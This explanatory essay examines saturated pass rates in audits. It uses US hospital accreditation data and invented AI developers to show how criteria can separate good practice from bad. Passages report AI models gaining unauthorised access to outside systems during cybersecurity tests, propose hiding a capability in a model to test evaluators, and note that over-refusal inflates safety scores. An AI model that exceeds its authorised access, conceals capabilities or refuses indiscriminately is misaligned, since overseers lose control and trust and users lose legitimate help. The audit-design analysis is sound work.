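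A certificate that everyone holds can also protect the weakest holder from scrutiny. An accredited US hospital is exempt from routine state inspections, and its managers can answer a worried board member with the same certificate that the best hospital in the country holds. In 2017, a Wall Street Journal article headlined "Watchdog Awards Hospitals Seal of Approval Even After Problems Emerge" led CMS to open an investigation. AI developers may gain similar protection in court, since California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit over harm. A barely adequate developer could then present the same verdict as an excellent one.

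Both sides of the argument depend on whether the passes are accurate, which the pass rate alone cannot show.

### How US hospitals become accredited

A hospital that wants Medicare to pay for its patients must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can prove that it meets them through an inspection by a state agency or by paying a private accreditor that CMS has approved. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), 82 per cent of participating hospitals used a private accreditor in the 2021 fiscal year. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, covered more than four fifths of those.

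Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) explain in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* that the accreditor's inspectors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months. Inspectors watch staff treat patients, examine the building, read medical records and check staff qualifications. Lam and colleagues add that inspections focus more on whether a hospital has the right resources and procedures than on whether its patients do well.

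Inspectors sort deficiencies by seriousness. A serious one, which CMS calls "condition-level", substantially limits the hospital's capacity to give adequate care or harms patients' health and safety. An accreditor must refuse to accredit a hospital if its first inspection finds a deficiency of this kind. The hospital can then submit a plan of correction, fix the problem and be inspected again, so a refusal may only delay accreditation.

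The table shows how rarely accreditors refused hospitals in the 2021 fiscal year, when the pandemic had delayed many inspections.

| Accreditor | First inspections | Renewal inspections | Refusals | Refusals per 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 35 | 878 | 4 | 0.4 |
| DNV | 42 | 125 | 13 | 7.8 |
| CIHQ | 14 | 54 | 4 | 5.9 |
| ACHC | 2 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 93 | 1,093 | 21 | 1.8 |

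DNV's refusal rate was about 18 times the Joint Commission's. DNV may have been stricter, but it also inspected many more newcomers for its size, and newcomers with a serious deficiency must be refused. Even if every refusal went to a newcomer, DNV would have refused 31 per cent of its newcomers and the Joint Commission 11 per cent. With so few hospitals, chance could explain some of that gap.

Another 59 hospitals withdrew from the Joint Commission's programme that year, almost 15 times as many as it refused. Some may have left to avoid a refusal, while others may have closed or changed accreditor. CMS also warns that the number of refusals may be a "false low", because accreditors have sometimes recorded serious deficiencies as minor ones.

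### What the government's inspectors found

For decades, CMS checked accreditors by sending state inspectors to some of the same hospitals. The state team carried out a full inspection within 60 days of the accreditor's and did not know what the accreditor had found. CMS then compared the two sets of findings.

In the 2019 fiscal year, state inspectors visited 99 accredited hospitals and found serious deficiencies in 48. In 42 of those 48, the accreditor had missed at least one serious deficiency, without recording a comparable problem even as a minor one. CMS divides the 42 by all 99 hospitals to get a "disparity rate" of 42 per cent. Dividing by the 48 instead gives 88 per cent, which is more useful for judging what a pass is worth because only those hospitals had a serious deficiency to miss. The 88 per cent is close to the 90 per cent of deficient developers that passed the imaginary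 lax audit described earlier.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, though. CMS counts an inspection as disparate if the accreditor missed one serious deficiency, even if it caught several others. A hospital may also have got worse in the weeks between the visits, or fixed some of what the accreditor found. State inspectors can be wrong too, but the comparison treats them as right. For these reasons, CMS cautions that a high disparity rate does not necessarily mean an accreditor performed badly.

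The missed deficiencies included other health and safety problems as well as faults in buildings, such as inadequate fire protection. In the 88 Joint Commission hospitals re-inspected that year, the disparity rate was 23 per cent for the physical environment and 31 per cent for other health and safety conditions. The following year the physical environment had the higher rate, at 35 per cent against 8 per cent, but the pandemic had cut the sample to 26 hospitals.

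Even with these reservations, it is hard to believe that nearly every hospital met the minimum, as the pass rate suggested. State inspectors judged that about half of a broadly representative sample did not. When they report a serious deficiency, CMS places the hospital under state supervision until it complies, and can eventually exclude it from Medicare. But state inspectors re-inspected only about 7 per cent of the hospitals that accreditors had inspected that year.

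CMS suspended the re-inspections in March 2020. Since 2024, it has had contractors accompany the accreditor's team and assess its work, as Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* explains. The contractors do not inspect the hospitals themselves. This spares hospitals a second visit and could show why inspectors miss things. But inspectors may take more care than usual when they know they are being watched, and without a separate inspection there is no independent count of what they missed.

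The accreditors themselves nearly always pass the government's reviews. From 2011 to 2021, CMS approved 53 applications from accreditors to start or renew a programme and denied none, though four applicants withdrew and eight submitted incomplete applications. CMS also scored accreditors on tasks such as keeping a database up to date and sending complete letters, and their average scores mostly exceeded 90 per cent. It dropped these measures in 2020 and acknowledged that they did not assess how well accreditors inspect hospitals. In 2025, it renewed its approval of the Joint Commission's hospital programme for five years (CMS, 2025).

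### Do patients do better at accredited hospitals?

Lam and colleagues tested whether accreditation was associated with better results for patients. They compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had chosen state inspection, using 4.2 million admissions of Medicare patients aged 65 or over in 2014. The patients were admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six types of surgery. They adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for hospital characteristics such as size and location.

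| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' ratings, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals had lower readmission rates for medical conditions, while state-inspected hospitals had higher patient ratings. No other differences between the two groups met the researchers' thresholds for statistical significance. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had similar death and readmission rates to those with other accreditors.

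Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, but the result for medical conditions is less clear. The difference of 0.4 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.8, so it would have been significant in a study with a single comparison. It was not significant here because the researchers made four main comparisons and therefore set a stricter threshold. If the difference is real, it amounts to about four fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions.

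The Joint Commission objected that the two groups of hospitals were too different to compare. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission responds to study* reports that 403 of the accredited hospitals had at least 400 beds, compared with four of the state-inspected ones. The Commission added that small hospitals rarely perform four of the six types of surgery, and that the study did not measure how sick patients were on admission. These criticisms are fair. Adjusting for size helps little when one group has so few large hospitals, and if large hospitals receive sicker patients, the study may understate the benefit of accreditation.

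A more basic limitation is that inspectors held both groups to the same federal minimum, so the study compares private inspection with state inspection and cannot show what would happen without either. It does suggest that a patient choosing between two hospitals learns little from knowing that one is accredited, as one would expect if nearly every hospital passes one inspection or the other.

Studies that compare accredited hospitals with unaccredited ones are somewhat more favourable. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, a South Korean study of heart attack patients, reports that earlier studies of this kind found a somewhat positive effect on short-term mortality but no clear effect on length of stay. Its own results resembled those of a Danish study, which found that hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards had lower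 30-day mortality but no difference in readmissions. However, hospitals that seek accreditation may have been better from the start.

Literature reviews also lean towards accreditation. *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (Pellegrini, 2019) cites a count of 170 studies, of which 79 per cent were favourable and 2 per cent negative. That count weights weak and strong studies equally. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five found no benefit, and none found harm overall.

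The favourable results on mortality in that review came from only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and a Danish one. Some of the favourable studies compared hospitals by how closely they complied with the accreditor's standards, and found lower mortality where compliance was high. Other studies found no such relationship. If the favourable studies are right, detailed inspection findings can distinguish between hospitals even when almost all of them pass.

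*Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared hospitals in 2004 and 2008 on 16 measures of whether patients with common diseases received recommended care. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission improved more than others. This fits the argument that accreditation changes practice, but the accredited hospitals already scored higher in 2004, and several of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission.

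*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of an inspection with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. Those admitted during the inspection were slightly less likely to die within 30 days. An inspection can apparently improve care, but some of the improvement may last only as long as the visit.

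### Removing half of the requirements

The Joint Commission has since decided that many of its requirements were unnecessary. After announcing a cut of 400 in 2023, it removed 714 from its hospital programme, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission streamlines accreditation process, removes over 700 requirements* (2025). FMLink's *The Joint Commission reduces standards by 50%* gives the latest reduction as about half. The revised standards took effect on 1 January 2026 (Joint Commission, 2025). The Joint Commission's chief executive, Jonathan Perlin, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul* that the new model drops standards "whose time has passed" and reduces the burden on clinicians.

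The cut is unlikely to make the verdict more informative, because hospitals must still meet the federal conditions and the Joint Commission was already refusing accreditation to fewer than 1 in 200. But it may make accreditation easier to interpret, because the new manual shows more clearly which requirements come from the government, and the public can now search the standards online. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Joint Commission announces key accreditation updates for 2026* lists the 14 "national performance goals" that make up the requirements beyond the federal minimum. They cover subjects such as staffing, infection control and suicide prevention.

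A new programme will also recognise outstanding practices at accredited hospitals. This resembles the "honors" grading that Harbaugh and Rasmusen analysed, in which most applicants receive a plain pass and the best receive honors. The recognition could help patients choose between hospitals if it is public and hard to earn.

It is too early to judge the results. The Joint Commission has told the US Senate that it visits about a third of the country's hospitals each year, so most have probably not yet had a full inspection under the new standards. Later inspections may show whether hospitals kept up the practices they no longer have to demonstrate.

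### What saturation does to each aim of an audit

An audit can enforce a minimum standard, rank organisations or find faults for them to fix. A near-universal pass makes an audit least useful for ranking. If all six developers pass, the result gives a buyer no reason to prefer one over another, even if every pass is accurate.

An audit that enforces a minimum can still do its job when everyone passes, as long as the passes are accurate. But a universal pass doesn't show whether all developers meet the minimum or the audit is missing failures. A scheme therefore needs evidence from outside the audit, such as findings from a second team that inspects a random sample without seeing the first team's results. US hospital accreditation looked far less successful after state inspectors ran such checks.

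Of an audit's purposes, finding faults depends least on the verdict. An auditor who passes all six developers but gives each a list of 15 repairs has been useful to all of them. A fall in the number of findings per audit is a warning sign if outside testers or incident reports keep revealing new problems.

One criterion every AI developer should meet is that employees lose access to the model weights within a day of leaving. The requirement is clear and easy to meet, and no developer has a good reason to miss it. An auditor can check it by comparing departure dates with the access logs. Six passes would be good news, and the criterion should stay in the audit even though it wouldn't distinguish between developers.

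Six passes should prompt suspicion if the criterion is that a developer's tests would reveal any dangerous capability before a model's release. Reliable tests of this kind are so hard to build that it would be surprising if all six companies had succeeded. More likely, the auditors checked only that the tests existed and that staff had run them. To find out, outside researchers could train a model to conceal a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill and ask each developer to test the model. If only two of the six found the skill, the auditors would have reason to withdraw the other four passes.

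## How can criteria be written so that they keep separating developers?

A criterion is more likely to keep separating developers if the auditor has to find out how well something works, not only whether it exists. There are at least seven ways to rewrite a criterion to require this. Most take more work than a yes-or-no question, and each can fail in a different way.

Take the criterion "has a process for reporting safety incidents". An incident here is something like a model under test reaching the open internet, or a filter against questions about weapons failing. Five imaginary developers all have a written policy, so all five pass:

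- Alder's staff report incidents quickly, and managers find and fix the causes.
- Birch's staff have mostly never read the policy.
- Cedar's staff report incidents quickly, but nobody investigates the reports.
- Elm's customer teams report and investigate well, but its research teams, which train and test the models, rarely report anything.
- Hazel has 25 employees, who tell each other about problems and fix them the same day but write very little down.

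### A ladder of levels

A ladder replaces yes or no with a series of levels, each of which adds a requirement.

| Level | What the auditor must find |
|---|---|
| 0 | No process |
| 1 | A written policy |
| 2 | Staff in every team report incidents |
| 3 | Managers also investigate the reports and fix the causes |
| 4 | The company also searches for incidents that nobody reported |

To place a developer on the ladder, the auditor reads the policy, interviews staff from several teams and follows a few reports from filing to repair. This might take several days, while reading the policy alone takes an hour. Alder reaches level 3, Cedar level 2 and Birch level 1. No developer reaches level 4, so the ladder can still record improvement, even by Alder.

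Auditors could easily disagree about the other two. A strict auditor would put Elm at level 1 because its research teams rarely report, while a lenient one might put it at level 3 because of its customer teams. Hazel would get level 3 from an auditor who believes its staff, but only level 1 from one who wants paperwork. If each auditor places 80 per cent of developers correctly, 10 per cent a level too high and 10 per cent a level too low, two auditors working separately would agree on only 66 per cent of developers. A scheme can raise agreement by publishing worked examples of borderline cases and having a second auditor score some of the developers.

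Developers can also reach a higher level without changing their practices, for instance by copying the wording of level 3 into their policies. If the levels require committees or dedicated departments, a company of 25 people can't move up, however well it handles incidents. It is safer for the criteria to describe what has to happen and let the developer decide who does it.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) tries out a ladder of this kind, called a maturity matrix, for individual AI systems. An assessor uses it to judge how closely a system follows best practice at each stage, from the decision to build it to monitoring after release. The matrix covers both the process and its results, because neither alone gives a full picture of quality. It comes with a chart of who is responsible for what, a template for the final report, and interview questions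 for everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects.

The researchers applied their framework to two systems, a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the framework was sound, usable in different organisations, and able to uncover problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

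These results suggest that the framework can help find faults, but two very different systems are too few to show whether its levels separate good practice from bad. The researchers also applied the framework themselves, and they call for larger and longer studies. A regulator would especially want to know whether two independent teams would place the same system at the same level.

### Records of use

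An auditor can ignore the policy and ask for every incident report from the past year, with the time of the incident, the time of the report, the investigation and the repair. Alder produces 120 reports, each with an investigation. Cedar produces 150 reports and no investigations, and Birch produces nothing. Elm's 90 reports look adequate until the auditor sorts them by team and sees that only two came from research. Hazel has three reports in total, which makes it look much like Birch. To be fair to small developers, the auditor could accept a chat thread as a record instead of requiring a form.

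A company may have few recorded incidents because few occurred or because nobody noticed them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, but found no further incidents as serious as those four.

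The number of incidents a developer has on record depends partly on how hard it looks for them. An auditor who marks developers down for recording more incidents would reward those that don't search. It would be better to ask how each known incident was discovered and how long that took.

Records can also show that a safeguard has stopped working while the policy stays the same. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, or automated filter. The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks. An auditor would have had no reason to suspect the gap from reading only the policy on filters, but might have spotted it in monthly logs of the filter's activity.

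Staff can pad an incident log with trivial reports or write up old incidents the week before the audit. Time stamps from the underlying computer systems make backdating harder, and the auditor can grade each report for severity and set aside the trivial ones. Grading takes time, and two auditors may grade the same report differently.

### A measured result

The auditor can also test the process directly by planting mock incidents over several months, with the help of one or two executives. A mock incident could be a transcript in which a test model appears to break into an outside system. The criterion might become "staff report at least 14 of 20 planted incidents within a day". The forensic laboratory in Houston used mock cases in a similar way to check its own analysts.

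| Developer | Planted incidents reported within a day | Likely range of the true rate (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 18 of 20 | 70 to 97 per cent |
| Cedar | 17 of 20 | 64 to 95 per cent |
| Elm | 14 of 20 | 48 to 85 per cent |
| Birch | 4 of 20 | 8 to 42 per cent |

The test clearly exposes Birch's problem. Cedar looks as good as Alder because the measurement stops when somebody files a report, and Cedar's problem starts after that. The gap between Alder and Elm could be due to chance.

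The auditor plants only five mock incidents at Hazel, because planting twenty among its 25 employees would soon have everyone expecting the next one. The staff report all five, so the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that they report at least 55 per cent of such incidents. This test is still much fairer to Hazel than counting its paperwork.

Mock incidents take a lot of work to prepare. They have to look real, and someone must be ready to call them off before staff shut down a product or alert a regulator. The auditor must also decide in advance whether telling a manager in the corridor counts as a report. Otherwise, two auditors could watch the same events and record different results.

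Staff could also score 20 out of 20 by reporting everything, which would make the real incidents hard to find. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that indiscriminate refusals can inflate a model's safety score in the same way, so Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. An auditor of incident reporting could add 20 harmless events, such as scheduled maintenance on a filter, and publish how many of them staff reported as incidents.

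### A sample chosen without notice

If Elm can choose which records to show, it will probably show records from its customer teams. An auditor who arrives without notice can draw 15 alerts at random from the customer teams and 15 from research, using the full list of the year's serious alerts, and ask for the matching reports by the end of the day. Elm produces 14 of the 15 reports for its customer teams and two of the 15 for research. If the auditor also asks what happened after each report, the answers will set Cedar apart too.

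A sample will usually reveal common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If staff failed to report 10 per cent of serious alerts, a random sample of 30 would miss every failure about 4 per cent of the time. If they failed to report 1 per cent, that would happen about 74 per cent of the time. Results also vary between samples. If a developer handles 80 per cent of alerts properly, one auditor might find 70 per cent and another 90 per cent without either making a mistake.

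The sample also can't cover anything missing from the list it is drawn from. Elm could omit a research system deliberately, or could forget it, much as Anthropic overlooked some transcripts in its first scan. The auditor can check the list against a source that the safety team doesn't control, such as the bills for computing time.

Surprise visits require standing permission to enter offices and read sensitive logs, which developers may resist. They can also give a misleading picture of a small company if its only security engineer is on holiday. Giving the company two days to respond would solve that, but it would also give a dishonest developer time to write any missing reports.

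### Private test content

Staff can rehearse for a test they have already seen. Suppose the auditors publish their 20 mock incidents and Birch drills its staff on them. The next year, Birch reports 18 of 20, the same as Alder. With 20 new incidents, it would again report about four. Auditors can prevent this by keeping the incidents private and replacing some of them every year. Brundage and colleagues include private test suites even in the lightest audits they propose.

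Writing convincing new incidents every year takes experts, and the incidents may leak when an auditor goes to work for a developer. Large developers can also hire former auditors to guess what the next incidents will be, which Hazel can't afford. If the auditor gives each developer a different set to limit leaks, some sets will be harder than others, which will make scores more difficult to compare.

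Technical tests of AI models saturate too. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined how eight developers tested whether their models could help amateurs make biological weapons. Automatically graded question-and-answer tests, some public and some private, made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's evaluations of this risk, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public tests. By June 2025, they clearly exceeded the experts on most of them, often with nearly perfect scores. The main exception was a test of practical virology so hard that expert virologists average 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialisms, though models had overtaken the experts on that test as well.

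A high score on these tests is a warning about the model. While models scored badly, developers could cite the scores as evidence that their models added little risk. They lost that evidence once every leading model scored highly, but the high scores didn't prove danger, because the tests leave out hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment, which some experts consider the main obstacles. In one test, models must find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, though a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make such weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule the risk out.

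Private tests avoid some of these problems but are hard for outsiders to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times a baseline score of 25 per cent, or 125 per cent, and Anthropic did not state the highest possible score. Developers also rarely ran each other's private tests, so readers couldn't compare their models. An outside auditor could give every developer's models the same private test, then publish the questions and scoring rules after retiring them. Ho and Berg also suggest running studies in real laboratories, perhaps every six months. These would provide much stronger evidence but cost more, and they could still mislead if the task were too easy or the participants had too little time.

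ai.rud.is reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research and development, in which AI does the research itself, had also saturated. The company still rated that risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for models that could help develop novel biological and chemical weapons.

### A minimum in each area

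The Responsible AI Institute's draft scheme set a minimum score for each broad area of an audit. The same idea works within a single criterion. For example, an auditor that scores incident reporting on three parts and requires an average of 60 per cent could also set a minimum score for each part.

| Developer | Speed of reporting | Investigation and repair | Coverage of research teams | Average |
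|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 85 | 90 | 88 |
| Cedar | 85 | 10 | 85 | 60 |
| Elm | 70 | 85 | 25 | 60 |
| Birch | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

Alder, Cedar and Elm all pass on their average scores, but only Alder passes if the auditor also requires at least 50 per cent on each part. Adding this requirement takes almost no extra work once the auditor has the scores.

Sound developers may fail through bad luck if they must meet a minimum score on every part of an audit. If an auditor has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly scoring a sound developer below the minimum on each part, and the errors are independent, the developer has a 14 per cent chance of failing at least one of three parts and a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one of ten. Having a second auditor recheck every failure would cut the 40 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, but it would also give deficient developers a second chance to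 pass. A scheme should therefore set minimums only for the few parts where strong results elsewhere should not make up for a weak one.

Developers will also tend to aim for exactly 50 per cent on their weakest part, and they may lobby for a lower minimum. For Hazel, the wording matters more than the number, because Hazel would automatically fail a minimum that requires a separate investigations team but not one that requires repairs within a week.

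### A margin above the cut-off

An auditor who has counted planted incidents can publish "18 of 20, minimum 14" instead of "pass". Readers can then see that Alder scored four above the minimum, Cedar three above and Elm exactly the minimum. This adds little work because the auditor already has the numbers.

Passing by a comfortable margin is much stronger evidence than barely passing, because luck plays a large part near a cut-off. If the standard is 70 per cent, a developer whose staff report only 60 per cent of incidents would still pass this test one time in four, but would pass by three or more incidents less than 2 per cent of the time.

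Readers may overinterpret small differences, such as the one-incident difference between Alder and Cedar, so the auditor should also publish the range of uncertainty. With only five planted incidents, Hazel's range would be much wider, and a careless reader might mistake this for poor performance. Where auditors judge a score instead of counting something, their disagreements may be larger than the margin. Developers may also spend money on improving a published number while neglecting things nobody measures. For security criteria, publishing a thin margin could help attackers choose targets, so the auditor might give the exact figure only to regulators and insurers.

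### What the rewritten criterion could look like

Planted incidents miss Cedar's failure to investigate, while written records make Hazel look like Birch. A good criterion will therefore usually combine several methods. One version would require that:

- staff report at least 14 of 20 planted incidents within a day, including at least half of those in research teams;
- at least 80 per cent of 30 serious alerts, drawn without notice, lead to a report, an investigation and a repair;
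- the auditor publishes both results with their uncertainty and replaces some of the planted incidents each year.

Alder would pass. Birch would fail both tests, Cedar would fail on investigations, and Elm would fail in its research teams. Hazel could take a smaller version, with five planted incidents and with interviews replacing some of the paperwork. Testing developers this way would cost far more than checking for a policy, so a scheme could afford it for perhaps five or ten of its most important criteria.

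### AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can apply the same criterion with very different access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell such audits apart. The table gives their estimates from January 2026, though they describe the costs as highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
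| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Can query several versions of the model and see some internal information | Most of what the company states | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to systems, plus safety documents, past incidents and interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
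| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware | Very little, beyond the absence of unknown ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

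"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume significant investment soon.

Birch could meet the incident criterion at AAL-1, where auditors can't detect gaps between documents and practice. At AAL-2, auditors read escalation logs and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. They would probably catch Birch and Cedar, but could miss Elm's research teams if they sampled only other teams. At AAL-3, they can examine any team and read internal messages about safety. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, which would help against a developer that deliberately hides incidents.

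The level measures how deeply the auditor looked, not how well the developer behaves. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. If Alder passes an AAL-1 audit and Birch fails an AAL-3 audit, readers can be fairly sure that Birch is deficient but know rather little about Alder. A buyer who saw only the labels might choose Birch because 3 is higher than 1, so a scheme should always publish the level and the findings together.

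A pass is stronger evidence when the audit is deeper, because a deeper audit should wrongly pass fewer deficient developers. If developers could choose the level, those with something to hide would choose AAL-1, the shallowest, so it is better for the scheme to set the level. But a uniform level could hurt small companies. If Hazel has revenue of $5 million a year, even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost it 6 per cent of that.

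Some assessors have already gone beyond testing a single product. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risks from AI agents the companies use internally. In October, Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That access is much more than AAL-1 requires, but the level also depends on how long the team stays and what it verifies for itself.

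### What a reasoned finding adds to a verdict

A reasoned finding gives the auditor's conclusion together with the reasons, evidence and remaining doubts. A bare verdict can leave much of this out. Anthropic's risk report argued that catastrophic risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) leaned towards agreeing. Under a pass/fail format, they would probably have had to record that tentative agreement as a pass.

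Their reasons were much less favorable to Anthropic. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

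Readers learn more from this than they would from a pass. They can see that the conclusion depends on the models' limits, so it may stop holding when Anthropic trains a more capable model, even if nothing else at the company changes. The board knows that monitoring needs work. A buyer could distinguish Anthropic from a developer whose risk is low because its safeguards are strong, though both would have passed.

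Readers can also see which parts of the developer's argument its conclusion depends on most. Anthropic made its case with eight claims. One was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, another was that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and several were that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The METR reviewers' reasoning supports the claim about capabilities better than the others.

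Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly shallow. It relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and they call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They disclosed all this at the start, so readers can discount the findings accordingly. METR (2026) was similarly open in an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, which listed public and non-public evidence separately.

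METR had much deeper access for its November review of the same risk report's section on automated research and development. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the "very low" rating its February report gave the same kind of risk. An auditor can therefore usefully judge whether the risk is low separately from whether the developer has shown that it is.

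Reasoned findings take longer to write and are harder to compare than scores. Two experts may weigh the same evidence differently, and a developer can quote "the risk is low" in a press release and leave out the rest. Fixed headings would help with both problems. For Elm, the auditor could write that the criterion is met in customer teams but not in research, where staff reported one of six planted incidents. The auditor would add that they worked at AAL-2 and did not read private messages, and that the finding would change if research staff reported at least five of six incidents in a repeat test.

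## When should criteria be made harder or retired?

A scheme should make a criterion harder when nearly every developer meets it but developers still differ in ways that matter to readers. Once those differences are gone, the scheme can stop awarding points for the criterion, though it should usually keep checking it. Either change makes scores from different years harder to compare, and developers may neglect a practice that no longer earns points.

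### Medicare's rule for "topped out" measures

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, scores hospitals and clinics on measures such as the share of patients who receive a recommended treatment. It calls a measure "topped out" when nearly all the scores are high and close together. CMS's *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP* (2017) gives two conditions, and a measure must meet both:

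- The 75th percentile, the score that a quarter of providers exceed, is within two standard errors of the 90th percentile, which a tenth exceed.
- The truncated coefficient of variation is 0.10 or less. To calculate it, CMS removes the lowest and highest 5 per cent of scores, then divides the standard deviation of the remaining scores by their mean.

That analysis covered dialysis clinics, but CMS has used the same conditions for hospitals. Morning Consult reports that the agency decided to remove 18 topped-out hospital measures in its rule for 2015.

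The table shows the rule applied to invented scores. The standard error here is the standard deviation of all the scores (3.6 points for aspirin, 9 for discharge instructions) divided by the square root of the number of organisations.

| | Aspirin after a heart attack, 900 hospitals | Clear discharge instructions, 900 hospitals | Same scores as for instructions, 12 AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
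| 75th percentile | 99.6 | 92 | 92 |
| 90th percentile | 99.8 | 96 | 96 |
| Gap between them | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Two standard errors | 0.24 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Truncated coefficient of variation | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Topped out? | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two columns have the same spread of scores but opposite results. With only 12 developers, the standard error is so large that a four-point gap no longer counts as a difference. An audit scheme that followed the rule would therefore drop a criterion that Medicare would keep.

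With thousands of organisations, the rule errs in the other direction. CMS tested 14 measures of dialysis care and found none topped out. For the share of patients receiving an adequate dose of dialysis, the 75th percentile was 96.0 per cent and the 90th was 97.7. Few patients would choose a clinic because of a 1.7-point difference, but with 6,101 clinics that difference amounted to about 20 standard errors.

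Removing the extreme scores is also risky in a small group. Five per cent of 12 developers is 0.6, so the analyst must remove either no scores or one at each end. Suppose 11 developers score between 95 and 99 on protecting their model weights, and one scores 20. If the analyst removes the highest and lowest scores, the criterion counts as topped out, even though the scores show a large gap between the one developer whose weights are easy to steal and the rest.

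The coefficient of variation depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. If developers' staff report 95 per cent of incidents on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the coefficient is 0.03. If the auditor records the 5 per cent that staff miss, the standard deviation is still 3 points but the coefficient is 0.6. CMS avoids this by converting percentages for which lower is better into ones for which higher is better before it calculates the coefficient.

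### A rule for a dozen developers

Medicare's timetable for individual clinicians is easier to adapt. According to Healthmonix's *2020 Topped Out MIPS Quality Measures*, a measure is topped out when the median score is at least 95 per cent and scores vary too little to distinguish clinicians meaningfully. Clinicians can then earn at most 7 points for the measures on its list, instead of the usual 10. A measure that stays topped out for three consecutive years may be removed in the fourth, after public comment. Measures with average scores at the very top can be removed sooner. The delay protects against removing a measure after one unusually good year. It doesn't stop clinicians, who choose many of the measures they report, from avoiding those on which they do badly.

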